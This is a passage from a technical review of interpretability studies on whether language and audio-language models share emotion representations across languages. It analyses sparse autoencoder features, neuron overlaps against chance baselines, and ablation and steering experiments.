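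Noise alone cannot easily explain all three figures. If the English, Spanish and French axes were noisy estimates of the same direction, the English–French cosine would be at least 0.47 × 0.46, or 0.22. The measured value is 0.16, which suggests some real difference between languages, but the gap is small and could disappear with another set of stories. The formula also ignores an error introduced by translation. Because all three languages use the same stories, each axis may partly separate story topics, such as acceptance letters and heavy traffic, which would make the cosines too high.

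These may not be cosines in the usual sense. The paper also reports "cosines" between Qwen3 models of different sizes, but an ordinary cosine can't be computed between hidden states with different numbers of dimensions. Those figures are probably correlations between the scores that two axes give to the same items. If the language figures are also correlations, and the items were the 28 video descriptions used elsewhere in the paper, unrelated axes would give values of around ±0.19 by chance. The English–French figure would then be indistinguishable from zero.

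A single direction per language may be too narrow a basis for comparison. When the researchers removed the valence axis from Qwen3-4B's hidden states and trained a new sentiment classifier on what was left, the AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.909 before the removal. Nearly all the information about sentiment was therefore also available along other directions. English and French could share most of their sentiment representation even if their hidden states vary most along different directions across nine stories.

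## Emotion features in English and Chinese

Sparse autoencoders allow a broader comparison between languages than a single valence direction does. They split hidden states into thousands of directions, called features. The list of features is the same for every language, so researchers can check whether English and Chinese emotion words activate the same ones. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues did this for 26 emotions in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. The journal version, *Decoding and controlling emotion in LLMs through human-aligned representational geometry* (2026), reports "a shared basis for cross-linguistic affective semantics".

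English and Chinese share more features than would be expected by chance. It is much less clear that these shared features represent emotion rather than word meaning in general.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's hidden states. It first converts a hidden state h into a much longer list of activations z, and then uses them to rebuild the hidden state:

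z = δ(W h + b)

ĥ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_L f_L

Here W and b are learned weights, and each f is the fixed direction of one feature. The function δ sets small values to zero, so no activation is negative and most are zero. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping few features active.

The hidden states of Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 dimensions, and the smallest autoencoder in the study has 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) used a larger autoencoder for the same model, in which about 81 of 131,072 features are active on a typical token.

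Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers hope that each feature represents only one. But a feature that activates on texts about an emotion may not represent that emotion. To find a confusion feature in Llama 3.1 8B, Presa and de Oliveira chose the feature that best picked out scenes of confusion. It promoted the words "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Steering with it produced scenes of people lost in cities, and the judges classified none of them as confusion.

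### From word associations to feature sets

Wu and colleagues built their feature sets from the Small World of Words, a project in which people see a cue word and give three words that it brings to mind. They used its English and Chinese data separately, in five steps:

1. For each emotion, they collected the words people gave in response to its name, and the cue words to which people responded with that name. This gave an average of 290 words per emotion in English and 241 in Chinese.
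2. They ran each word through the model and recorded its feature activations at one layer. The main analysis of Gemma used layer 9, about a quarter of the way through the model, because replacing the hidden states with their reconstructions did the least damage there.
3. They kept the ten words whose activations had the highest cosine similarity to those of the emotion's name.
4. They took every feature that was active on at least one of these words. This gave an average of 1,277 features per emotion in English and 1,353 in Chinese.
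5. They merged the features for all 26 emotions into one set per language, with 8,249 features in English and 7,947 in Chinese.

They never checked whether a feature responds more to emotion words than to other words. A word like "joyful" may activate features for adjectives or for the ending "-ful", and these enter the set along with any feature for joy. This is probably why at most 260 words per language were enough to put half the dictionary's features in the set.

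Some of the Chinese emotion names are also loose translations. The word for "disgust" is closer to "fed up", and the one for "awe" is closer to "respect". One of the 26 categories is "entrapment", translated as the Chinese word for a trap, but the standard list of emotions the study follows has "entrancement" instead. These mismatches would tend to reduce the overlap for those emotions.

### How many features two unrelated sets would share

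Two sets that each cover half of a dictionary will overlap heavily even if they have nothing to do with each other. If a set of a features and a set of b features are drawn at random from a dictionary of N, the expected overlap is a × b / N. For Gemma's layer 9, this is

8,249 × 7,947 / 16,384 ≈ 4,001

The two sets share 5,662 features, about 1.4 times the 4,001 expected by chance. The English set contains 71% of the Chinese features, compared with an expected 50%. Sampling luck can't explain the difference, since the overlap of two random sets would rarely be more than 100 away from 4,001.

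The supplement gives the set sizes for other layers, so the same calculation can be done for them. To correct for set size, the last column of the table shows the excess over chance as a percentage of the largest possible excess, which would occur if the smaller set lay entirely inside the larger one.

| Model and layer | Dictionary | English | Chinese | Shared by chance | Actually shared | Excess, % of maximum |
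|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 16,384 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 4,001 | 5,662 | 42 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 16,384 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 1,063 | 2,899 | 67 |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 16,384 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 186 | 754 | 53 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 32,768 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 3,783 | 7,860 | 60 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 32,768 | 7,796 | 9,628 | 2,291 | 5,089 | 51 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 32,768 | 3,790 | 4,799 | 555 | 1,765 | 37 |

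The overlap between English and Chinese emotion features exceeds chance at every layer. The corrected measure of overlap is highest in the middle of Gemma but falls steadily with depth in Llama. The Gemma layer used for the main analysis has the least overlap of the three.

The study also used a wider autoencoder for Gemma, but gives its size inconsistently, as 131,072 features in the methods and about 32,000 in the supplement. At layer 9, this autoencoder's English and Chinese sets have 17,252 and 17,899 features and share 6,854. That overlap is nearly three times the 2,356 expected by chance if the autoencoder has 131,072 features, but well below the 9,424 expected if it has 32,768. The larger size is more plausible, since every other overlap in the study is above chance.

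### Why an overlap above chance need not involve emotion

The chance formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to enter a set, but some features are active far more often than others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) discusses features that are active on more than 10% of all tokens. Such features will enter almost any set built from a few hundred words, in either language and on any subject.

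This could account for the whole excess at layer 9. Suppose half of the 16,384 features each had an 81% chance of entering a set, and the other half a 19% chance, whatever the words were about. Each set would then contain about 8,192 features, and two independent sets would share

8,192 × 0.81² + 8,192 × 0.19² ≈ 5,670

That nearly matches the actual overlap of 5,662, even though none of these features has to be related to emotion. The real probabilities are unknown, but Wu and colleagues could estimate them by applying their procedure to words for furniture or weather.

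The overlap looks stronger for individual emotions, whose English and Chinese sets share 485 features on average, compared with about 105 expected by chance. However, common features inflate this comparison too, and the study does not report overlaps for mismatched pairs, such as English joy and Chinese sadness. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses such a baseline for sentences in Gemma models, comparing the feature overlap between paraphrases with that between unrelated sentences.

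The autoencoder may also exaggerate sharing. Andrylie and colleagues note that the public autoencoders for Gemma 2 were trained mainly on English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that such autoencoders represent features of other languages weakly or not at all. It compared autoencoders that differed only in whether their training text was English or multilingual. The multilingual ones gave better control over which language Gemma 2 9B wrote in, with smaller gains in Llama 3.1 8B. If an autoencoder has few features for Chinese, it has to represent Chinese words with features learned from English, and the two languages will seem to share more than they do in the model.

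Differences in script could have the opposite effect. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites evidence that a language normally written in a non-Latin script activates largely different features when it is written in Latin letters. Some of the Chinese features missing from the English set may therefore respond to Chinese characters rather than to anything about emotion in Chinese.

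### Valence and arousal in three dimensions

Wu and colleagues compressed the feature activations of 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words into three dimensions to see how the emotions are arranged. All three dimensions correlated significantly with people's ratings of valence and of arousal, in both languages and both models.

These correlations are less surprising because the compression method used the emotion labels. It pulled words with the same label together, and those words tend to have similar ratings. If it had formed 26 tight clusters and placed them at random, correlations of around 0.2 in either direction would be typical, because there would effectively be only 26 independent points. Even these correlations would be highly significant in a test that treats thousands of words as independent.

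The researchers also fitted the compression separately for each language. Both languages could therefore have a valence dimension without sharing any features for it.

### Predicting ratings of English and Chinese words

The prediction experiments test sharing more directly, using published ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. Wu and colleagues ran each word through the models and trained a regression to predict its ratings from its feature activations. The regression was a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on words held back from training.

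They compared three groups of features:

- all features in the dictionary;
- common features, which are in both the English and the Chinese emotion sets;
- outside features, which are in neither set.

In one experiment, they trained and tested the regression in the same language. In the other, they trained it on English and tested it on Chinese, or the reverse. The paper shows the correlations as bars in a chart without stating their values, but the text describes four results:

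- The common features predicted ratings about as well as all features together, with no significant difference.
- The common features did significantly better than the outside features, both within and across languages.
- Prediction across languages was less accurate than within a language.
- Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

The pattern was consistent across models, layers and dictionary sizes. The number of features can't explain why the common features did better, since layer 31 of Gemma has only 754 common features and 13,449 outside ones.

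The outside features are still a weak control. This group includes only features that are inactive on every one of up to 520 emotion words in the two languages. Many of them probably respond to things that rarely occur in single words, such as computer code or the structure of long texts. These features would also be zero for most of the rated words, so they would give the regression almost no information. The comparison may therefore show only that features that respond to ordinary words predict word ratings better than features that don't.

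A better control would be a random group of features the same size as the common group, matched for how often they are active on the rated words. It would be even better to repeat the whole procedure with 26 categories unrelated to emotion, such as tools and animals, and use the features common to both languages as the control. If these features predicted valence equally well, there would be no reason to call the original group emotion features.

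The study also leaves out the features found in only one language's set. At layer 9 of Gemma, 2,587 features are only in the English set and 2,285 only in the Chinese set. If the Chinese-only features improved predictions of Chinese ratings but not of English ones, that would be direct evidence of a language-specific component. The common features did as well as all features, which suggests that this component adds little. However, the comparison used an unpaired test on results pooled from different layers, which could easily miss a small difference.

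### What cross-language prediction shows

A regression trained on English ratings can predict Chinese ratings only if some features respond to related words in both languages. Successful prediction therefore rules out fully separate representations, but the shared features might represent something other than valence.

With thousands of features for concepts shared between languages, the regression could predict valence across languages even if the model had no representation of valence. For example, the model might have a feature for war that is active on the word in both languages. The regression would learn from the English ratings that words with this feature are unpleasant, and would then correctly predict a low rating for the Chinese word. The model would provide the shared concept of war, but the link to unpleasantness would come from the English ratings.

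The choice of test words makes this more likely. The cross-language experiment used only words that appear in both rating lists, so each English word has a Chinese counterpart. The researchers don't say whether they kept a word out of the training data when its translation was in the test data. If they didn't, the regression could do well just by matching words to their translations. A stricter test would keep translations of the test words out of the training data, and ideally exclude whole topics too. For example, a regression trained without any words about war would have to predict their valence from something more general.

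The lower accuracy across languages could mean that English and Chinese emotion representations partly differ, but the human ratings also differ, partly for cultural reasons. Suppose a regression predicts English ratings with a correlation of 0.7, and the English and Chinese ratings of translated words correlate at 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, the regression's predictions should correlate with the Chinese ratings at about 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, even if the model represents both languages identically. Decision trees also split the data at fixed activation levels, which, like a probe's threshold, may not transfer to another language even when the feature does.

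Wu and colleagues attribute the weaker results for arousal to the ratings, which vary more across people and languages for arousal than for valence. That variation would limit any method, however well the model represents arousal.

### Smaller sets chosen by their effect

Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, gave seven Gemma and Llama models descriptions of emotional experiences and asked which of six emotions each description implied. To select features, they set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the score for the correct emotion changed. They kept features that strongly affected particular emotions, and looked for the smallest group that accounted for most of the effect.

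This left an average of 3.3 features per emotion at each layer, compared with the 1,277 that Wu and colleagues found for English at layer 9 of Gemma. The tasks differ, but most of the 1,277 probably have little to do with how a model identifies an emotion. Removing the selected features also had a larger effect in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, it changed fewer than 20% of the model's correct answers at the earliest layers with any selected features, and up to about 80% at the final layers. Layer 9 may therefore be too early to show the features that matter most.

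Shu and colleagues' method would suit a comparison between languages, though they did not make one. Two random sets of 3.3 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would share 3.3² / 16,384, or about 0.0007 features, on average. If researchers selected the features for fear separately in English and Chinese, finding even one in both sets would be strong evidence of sharing.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) comes closer to this design, though not for emotion specifically. It compares the 20 features that were most useful to a text classifier in each of five languages, including English and Chinese. Many of the top features were useful in more than one language, though the sets were not identical.

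Researchers have found few language-specific features, but they were not looking for emotion features. Andrylie and colleagues identified only 540 among two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. A feature counted only if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in its language. A feature for an emotion that the model represents only in Chinese would be active far too rarely to qualify.

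### Steering with English and Chinese features

To steer the models, Wu and colleagues reduced each emotion's set to the features that contributed most to the main activation patterns of its ten words. For fear in English, this cut 986 features to 45. In Llama, about four features per emotion were enough. The researchers then summed these features' directions and added a multiple of the sum to the prompt's hidden states.

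The study measured the effect of steering only in English. The models wrote sentences containing each of 400 neutral words, and a classifier scored the sentences for six emotions. In both models, the score for the target emotion rose steadily as steering got stronger. The study compared these results only with weaker or no steering, not with steering by vectors made from random features.

For Chinese, the paper gives three example answers from Gemma. In one, which was steered towards sadness, an athlete who has just come from behind to win a competition describes feeling empty and hopeless. Another, steered towards confusion, was less successful because it describes loneliness and pain instead.

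It is unclear whether these examples show transfer between languages, because two captions conflict. According to a figure caption, the researchers used separate vectors for each language, so the examples would show only steering within Chinese. According to the caption for the Chinese examples, the vectors came from the English emotion set. If so, English features changed the emotion of Chinese text, but three selected examples can't show how reliably this works. The researchers could test this by steering the same Chinese prompts with English, Chinese and random vectors and having Chinese speakers judge the results.

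Presa and de Oliveira report more direct evidence of transfer. They used scenes written in English to search Gemma 2 9B for single features that make it express a particular emotion, and found one for each of twelve emotions, including anger, awe and boredom. All twelve passed all eight cross-lingual checks, in which other language models judged the emotion of the steered text. They also found that the emotion carried over to other languages better than the wording did. The same features worked across languages without refitting, which supports the existence of a shared component that can influence what the model writes. However, they used only two random seeds for the cross-lingual tests, and steering does not show whether the model uses these features when it reads emotional text in other languages.

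## Emotion neurons compared across languages

Neurons are part of the model itself, so researchers can compare them across languages without an autoencoder, which might make the languages look more alike than they are. Two 2026 studies did this for emotion, one with a text classifier and the other with models that take speech as input. Both listed the neurons that respond most to an emotion in each language, and the lists overlap only partly. The speech study also switched these neurons off. Neurons picked from English recordings affected emotion recognition in other languages too, usually more than neurons picked from those languages' own recordings, so the languages share more than the overlap suggests.

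### A text classifier trained on English tweets

In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied XLM-R base, a 12-layer model trained on text in 100 languages. They used a version further trained on English tweets to classify texts as joy, love, anger, fear, sadness or neutral, and ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text.

The neurons in this study are the 768 values in the layer 11 hidden state of a special token that represents the whole text. The researchers standardized each neuron within each language by subtracting its mean over that language's texts and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the offsets between languages that can make a probe fail. They then averaged each neuron over the texts with the same emotion label.

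The averages agree well between languages. The rank correlation, apparently computed over the 768 neurons, was 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian, 0.90 between Dutch and Japanese, 0.84 between Arabic and Slovenian, and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. Singh and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how closely the languages are related. They suggest that Dutch and Japanese, which are unrelated, correlate strongly because XLM-R was trained on a lot of text in both.

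These correlations describe the classifier, and XLM-R may not have had the same shared patterns before its emotion training. That training used only English and taught the upper layers one pattern per label. The classifier probably labels a Japanese tweet as sad because layer 11 contains something like the English pattern for sadness. The study also doesn't report correlations between different emotions, so it doesn't show whether the agreement is specific to each emotion.

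The classifier is also weak. Its macro-F1, the average across the six classes of a score combining precision and recall, was 0.35 in Arabic, 0.42 in Japanese, 0.43 in Dutch and 0.44 in Slovenian. A perfect classifier would score 1, and random guessing on a balanced test would score about 0.17. The average for "sad" texts therefore includes many that the model classifies as something else.

### Neurons active in one language or in all four

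Singh and colleagues call a neuron "polyglot" if its average for some emotion exceeds 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if that average is high in only one. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons were polyglot and 35% were monolingual. The researchers describe the rest as weakly active. Polyglot neurons were more common for fear and joy than for love.

The study found twice as many monolingual as polyglot neurons despite correlations of around 0.9, a pattern that a cutoff can produce by itself. With the cutoff at 0.5, a neuron that averages 0.51 in Arabic and 0.49 in the other three languages counts as monolingual. Suppose the averages follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.86 between any two languages, the mean of the four correlations above. If the cutoff is one standard deviation above the average neuron, about 8% of neurons will pass it in all four languages and 9% in exactly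 one. At two standard deviations, the figures are 0.7% and 2.3%. A higher cutoff therefore makes the same neurons look more language-specific, and the study gives no reason for choosing 0.5. The cutoff also misses neurons whose activity drops for an emotion, which can be just as informative.

Slovenian had 13 monolingual neurons, Japanese had 98 and Arabic had 111. The paper gives no count for Dutch, but if the 35% refers to all 768 neurons, Dutch had about 47. Singh and colleagues attribute Slovenian's low count to its similarity to English and its smaller amount of training text, which they think makes the model rely on representations common to all languages when processing Slovenian. They attribute the high counts for Japanese and Arabic to those languages' distance from English.

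Classifier accuracy would explain the counts equally well. The classifier is most accurate in Slovenian, followed by Dutch, Japanese and Arabic, and the counts rise in the same order. Where it makes more errors, the averages mix several patterns and differ more from the averages in other languages.

Small samples could also make neurons appear monolingual. An average of 16 standardized values has a standard error of 0.25, so a neuron unrelated to an emotion would exceed 0.5 by chance about 2% of the time. About 13% of unrelated neurons would exceed 0.5 for at least one of the six emotions, and few of those would also do so in the other three languages. With 100 texts per emotion, this would almost never happen. The paper doesn't report how many texts were used for each average.

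Singh and colleagues did not switch off any neurons, though they propose doing so as a next step. Their results therefore can't show whether the classifier uses the polyglot neurons, or whether the monolingual neurons matter only in their own language.

### Valence and arousal neurons without emotion training

De Varda and Marelli (2024), in *The Emergence of Semantic Units in Massively Multilingual Models*, had already compared neuron overlap across languages with chance in XLM-R and multilingual BERT, without further training either model. They used words from 13 languages that people had rated for valence and arousal, with each word placed in 15 Wikipedia sentences. They trained a separate probe for each language to predict the ratings from hidden states. They then selected the 100 of 768 neurons with the largest probe weights at the layer where the probes worked best.

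Two random sets of 100 neurons from a layer of 768 would share about 13 on average. In XLM-R, the valence sets shared more than this in 77 of the 78 language pairs, and the excess was statistically significant in 66. For arousal, the overlap was above chance in all 78 pairs and significant in 74. The overlap was weaker in multilingual BERT, where 62 pairs were above chance for each property, but only 13 were significant for valence and 16 for arousal. Since the probes never saw two languages together, and the models had no emotion training in English, the overlap in XLM-R is better evidence of sharing in the model itself than the correlations in the fine-tuned classifier.

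De Varda and Marelli also tested eight neurons on Finnish, which had played no part in choosing them. Each neuron had ranked in the top 100 for at least seven languages, and two had for 11. Six of the eight predicted Finnish ratings significantly, and five did so better than random neurons from the same layer. The random neurons also did better than chance, however, which suggests that the model stores valence and arousal redundantly across many neurons. Reichman and colleagues' emotion subspaces in Llama are consistent with this, since they combine many dimensions. If many neurons carry nearly the same information, probes for two languages may give weight to different neurons even when the model represents emotion the same way in both.

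In this study, languages with more overlap also had more accurate probes. De Varda and Marelli suggest that sharing may improve a language's representations, or that better representations may converge on a shared form. Alternatively, a less accurate probe may rank the neurons less reliably, which would lower the measured overlap even if the representations were identical.

### How the speech study selects neurons

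*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons in four open models that take speech as input and answer in text: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Each model classified recordings as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. The study looked for emotion neurons using recordings in eight languages (Amharic, Moroccan Arabic, Bengali, English, Italian, Mandarin, Polish and Urdu) and held back French, German, Persian and Russian for testing.

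The neurons here are gates inside each layer, which control how strongly the layer's internal signals pass through. The selection has four steps:

1. For each emotion in each language, take up to 50 recordings that the model classifies correctly.
2. For each neuron, compute the share of tokens on which its gate is positive.
3. Find the emotion with the highest share, subtract the second-highest share, and give the neuron this margin as its score for the top emotion. Its score for every other emotion is zero.
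4. For each emotion in each language, keep the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores.

For example, if a neuron's gate is positive on 40% of tokens in angry speech, 25% in fearful speech and less in the rest, the neuron scores 0.15 for anger and zero for the other emotions.

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the margin for models where many neurons vary widely in activity between cultures. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) showed that the choice of score matters a great deal. Switching off the neurons that were most often active for an emotion in Audio Flamingo 3 lowered accuracy by 35 points for both that emotion and the others, because those neurons were important for the whole task. Switching off neurons chosen by margin lowered accuracy by 15 points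 for the target emotion and raised it by about one point for the others. In all three models tested, switching off random sets of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point or less.

Counting only correct answers gives cleaner data but leaves very little for some emotions. MiniCPM recognized only 36 fearful recordings across the eight languages, and none in Arabic or Polish.

### Jaccard overlap and its chance level

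Zhao, Koehn and colleagues compared two languages' sets of emotion neurons using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. Most language pairs scored below 0.10, and the highest scored 0.15 or 0.16. The researchers call this overlap "minimal".

It is nevertheless far above chance. If each set contains a fraction p of all neurons, two random sets will share a fraction p², and together they will cover 2p − p². The expected index is therefore

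p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.005, the index expected by chance is 0.005 / 1.995, or about 0.0025. In a model with 500,000 such neurons, each set would contain 2,500, and two random sets would share about 12. An index of 0.10 would mean about 455 shared neurons, which is 18% of each set and more than 36 times the number expected by chance.

The chance level also depends on the size of the sets. De Varda and Marelli's sets, which contain 13% of a layer, would have an index of 0.07 by chance, but the same value could be well above chance in a study with smaller sets.

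Like the chance formula for autoencoder features, this one assumes that every neuron is equally likely to enter a set. But a neuron whose gate is almost always or almost never positive can't have a large margin for any emotion. If only 2.75% of neurons varied enough to be candidates, unrelated sets drawn from them would reach an overlap of 0.10 by chance. The overlap between different emotions, such as English anger and Urdu sadness, would be a better baseline, but the study doesn't report it.

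Neurons that encode social biases also overlap little between languages. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared them in four languages and found overlaps of 6.6% to 30.6%. When it grouped the neurons by type of bias, the overlaps ranged from 11.4% to 80.8%.

### Why rankings can agree when the top sets differ

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues also compared the neurons' full rankings across languages. The rank correlation was mostly between 0.10 and 0.25 in Audio Flamingo and Kimi-Audio, and reached about 0.6 in MiniCPM. Even with a correlation of 0.6, two languages can share few of their top-ranked neurons.

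The top 0.5% is an extreme group, and a neuron can drop out of it after a small change in its score. Suppose the scores in two languages follow bell curves with a given correlation. The top sets would then overlap as follows:

| Correlation between scores | Share of each top set in common | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 51% | 0.34 |

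Even with a correlation of 0.9, half of the top neurons in one language would be missing from the other's list. These figures are only a rough guide, because real margins don't follow a bell curve and most are zero for any one emotion. But they do show that an index below 0.10 is not evidence of separate emotion systems.

Part of the disagreement must come from noise, because each set depends on at most 50 recordings per emotion. As with the valence axes from translated stories, repeating the selection on different recordings in the same language would show how much of it is noise. In a related test in the study, the effect of switching the neurons off levelled off at about 50 recordings as more were added. This doesn't show that the selection itself is stable, since two different sets of redundant neurons could have the same effect.

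### Splitting activity into shared and language-specific parts

A neuron's full pattern of activity reveals more than its place in a top set. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues wrote the share of tokens on which a gate is positive, for language ℓ and emotion e, as a sum:

P(ℓ, e) = m + u(ℓ) + b(e) + g(ℓ, e) + noise

Here m is the neuron's baseline activity, and u(ℓ) is how much more or less active it is in language ℓ, whatever the emotion. The effect of emotion e shared by all languages is b(e), and g(ℓ, e) is the further adjustment for that emotion in language ℓ. The shared component of the emotion representation is therefore b, and the language-specific component is g.

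Take a neuron with these values:

| | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Urdu | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The baseline m is the average of all four values, 0.40. The neuron averages 0.35 in English and 0.45 in Urdu, so u is −0.05 and +0.05. It averages 0.50 for anger and 0.30 for sadness, so b is +0.10 and −0.10. For English anger, these terms add up to 0.40 − 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.45, but the actual value is 0.50, so g is +0.05. The other three values of g are also 0.05 in size. The neuron responds more to anger than to sadness in both languages, but the difference is three times as large in English.

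The shared fraction is

variance of b / (variance of b + variance of g)

For the example, this gives 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8 before correcting for noise and for the small size of the table. Across the top-ranked emotion neurons, the corrected fraction was 0.30 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.43 in Audio Flamingo, 0.52 in Kimi-Audio and 0.59 in MiniCPM. Correcting for noise changed these figures by no more than 0.03, so chance variation in the recordings' tokens doesn't explain the language-specific part.

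If b and g vary independently, the shared fraction equals the expected correlation between a neuron's emotion profiles in two languages, once noise is removed. Under that assumption, the profiles of a typical emotion neuron in Qwen2.5-Omni correlate at only 0.30 between languages. The correlations in the XLM-R classifier were much higher, but that model had learned a single set of emotion labels and was tested only on tweets.

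The neuron selection method probably raises the shared fraction. The researchers calculated the fraction for neurons with large margins in the combined data from all eight languages, and neurons with a large b are more likely to have a large combined margin. Selecting neurons with data from a single language would probably give a lower fraction.

The fraction also varies by emotion. Averaged over the four speech models, it was 0.52 for neutral, 0.50 for fear, 0.43 for both anger and sadness, and lowest for happiness, at 0.41. Singh and colleagues also found that fear was widely shared, but they found the same for joy, which they expected because joy is often considered a universal emotion.

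### Why pooling languages finds neurons that transfer

Neurons selected in one language may have high scores because of b or because of g, and only b carries over to a new language. Averaging over several languages leaves b unchanged, while the values of g partly cancel out. If f is the shared fraction in one language, the fraction after averaging over n languages is

f / (f + (1 − f) / n)

Averaging over eight languages would raise the shared component's share from 0.30 to 0.77 in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.59 to 0.92 in MiniCPM. A ranking based on the average therefore depends mostly on the shared component, even when it is the smaller part in each language.

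Zhao, Koehn and colleagues tried three ways of combining languages. The first ranks each neuron by its lowest score in any language, so that a single weak result rules it out. The second adds up the activity counts from all languages and calculates the margin from the totals. The third, which they call consistency-regularized fusion, standardizes the scores within each language and ranks neurons by

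average score − λ × standard deviation across languages

where λ sets the penalty for inconsistency.

The penalty contributed little. Results were best when λ was small, became much worse above about 1, and approached those of random neurons at 3. The lowest-score method, the strictest about consistency, was the weakest of the three in most cases. A strict rule favours neurons that are uniformly weak, and it can reject a good neuron because one language has too few recordings to measure it well. The benefit thus comes from averaging. In the two models with complete data for every language and emotion, the sets from the second method had a Jaccard index of 0.98 with sets chosen directly by the estimated shared component.

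The researchers used λ = 0.3 for their main results. They chose this value after looking at results averaged over all 12 languages, so the held-out languages somewhat influenced the method. The bias is probably small, because small values of λ gave similar results.

### Switching the neurons off and amplifying them

Zhao, Koehn and colleagues set the selected gates to zero to test whether the models use these neurons, and multiplied the same gates by 1.5 to steer the models. They measured both effects with a selectivity score in percentage points of accuracy. If switching off the anger neurons lowers accuracy on angry speech by 12 points, and switching off other emotions' neurons lowers it by 2 on average, the score for anger is −12 − (−2) = −10. The subtraction removes the effects of general damage to the model and general shifts such as answering "neutral" less often.

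The results for the four held-out languages are below. "Best single" is whichever of the eight languages gave the strongest result, and "pooled" is the third method with λ = 0.3.

| Model | Off: English | Off: best single | Off: pooled | Amplified: English | Amplified: best single | Amplified: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −5.64 | −5.64 (English) | −9.93 | +2.72 | +2.72 (English) | +4.00 |
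| Kimi-Audio | −12.80 | −15.02 (Urdu) | −19.31 | +4.70 | +5.15 (Urdu) | +6.34 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −7.86 | −9.47 (Mandarin) | −9.51 | +4.70 | +5.48 (Mandarin) | +6.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −6.77 | −6.77 (English) | −7.86 | +3.14 | +3.97 (Mandarin) | +3.64 |

Pooled neurons outperformed English-derived ones in every comparison. In MiniCPM, amplifying the pooled neurons gave a gain of 6.48 points, compared with 4.70 for the English-derived neurons, and the pooled set was ahead in all four held-out languages. The pooled set's advantage over the best single-language set is less certain. Switching neurons off in MiniCPM put the pooled set ahead of the Mandarin set by only 0.04 points.

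Qwen2.5-Omni is the exception, since amplifying its Mandarin neurons worked slightly better than amplifying the pooled ones. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues connect this to the model's low shared fraction, which is the smallest among the four models and leaves less for pooling to recover. They don't claim a general relationship. MiniCPM has the highest shared fraction but gained very little from pooling when the neurons were switched off.

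The results for neurons selected from a single language may matter more for the question of sharing. Singh and colleagues reported a mixture of shared and language-specific neurons, but without interventions they could not test whether neurons from one language work in another. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues nevertheless cite them as showing that emotion neurons found in one language fail to generalize to others. The speech study did test this and found that neurons from one language do work in others. In Kimi-Audio, neurons selected from Urdu had an average score of −15.02 in the four held-out languages, nearly the same as the −15.90 in Urdu itself.

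Switching off the neurons selected from English often had a stronger selective effect on another language than switching off the neurons selected from that language. This was the case in 22 of the 28 comparisons (seven languages in four models) that can be made from the scores in the appendix. In Kimi-Audio, for example, the neurons selected from Moroccan Arabic scored −6.5 in that language, while the English ones scored −16.0.

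If each language had its own emotion neurons, the set identified from a language's own recordings should usually have the largest effect on that language when switched off. The results fit better with a large shared group of neurons that can be identified more reliably from some recordings than from others. Averaged over all 12 languages, the single-language set with the largest effect came from Urdu in Kimi-Audio and from Mandarin in MiniCPM. English was therefore not always the best source, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises because the models are English-centred.

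The size of the effects depends on how well a model recognizes emotion before any neurons are switched off. Average accuracy was 56% in Kimi-Audio, 46% in Audio Flamingo, 30% in MiniCPM and 29% in Qwen2.5-Omni, where guessing would give 20%. MiniCPM answered "neutral" so often that it recognized 99% of neutral recordings but under 1% of fearful ones, so switching off its fear neurons could hardly lower its accuracy on fear. This may be why anger, happiness and sadness showed the largest effects even though neutral and fear had the highest shared fractions. Low accuracy also makes it hard to compare languages. Switching off the pooled neurons in MiniCPM gave a score of −14.0 in Amharic and −1.4 in Polish, but its accuracy in Polish was only 21% beforehand.

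### Leaving out one language at a time

To see whether a few languages accounted for the success of the pooled neurons, the researchers left out each of the eight languages in turn, selected the neurons again from the other seven, and repeated the tests. No single language explained the gains. Leaving out almost any language, including those with little training text, weakened the effect of switching the neurons off, though the amount varied between test languages. It made less difference to the effect of amplifying them.

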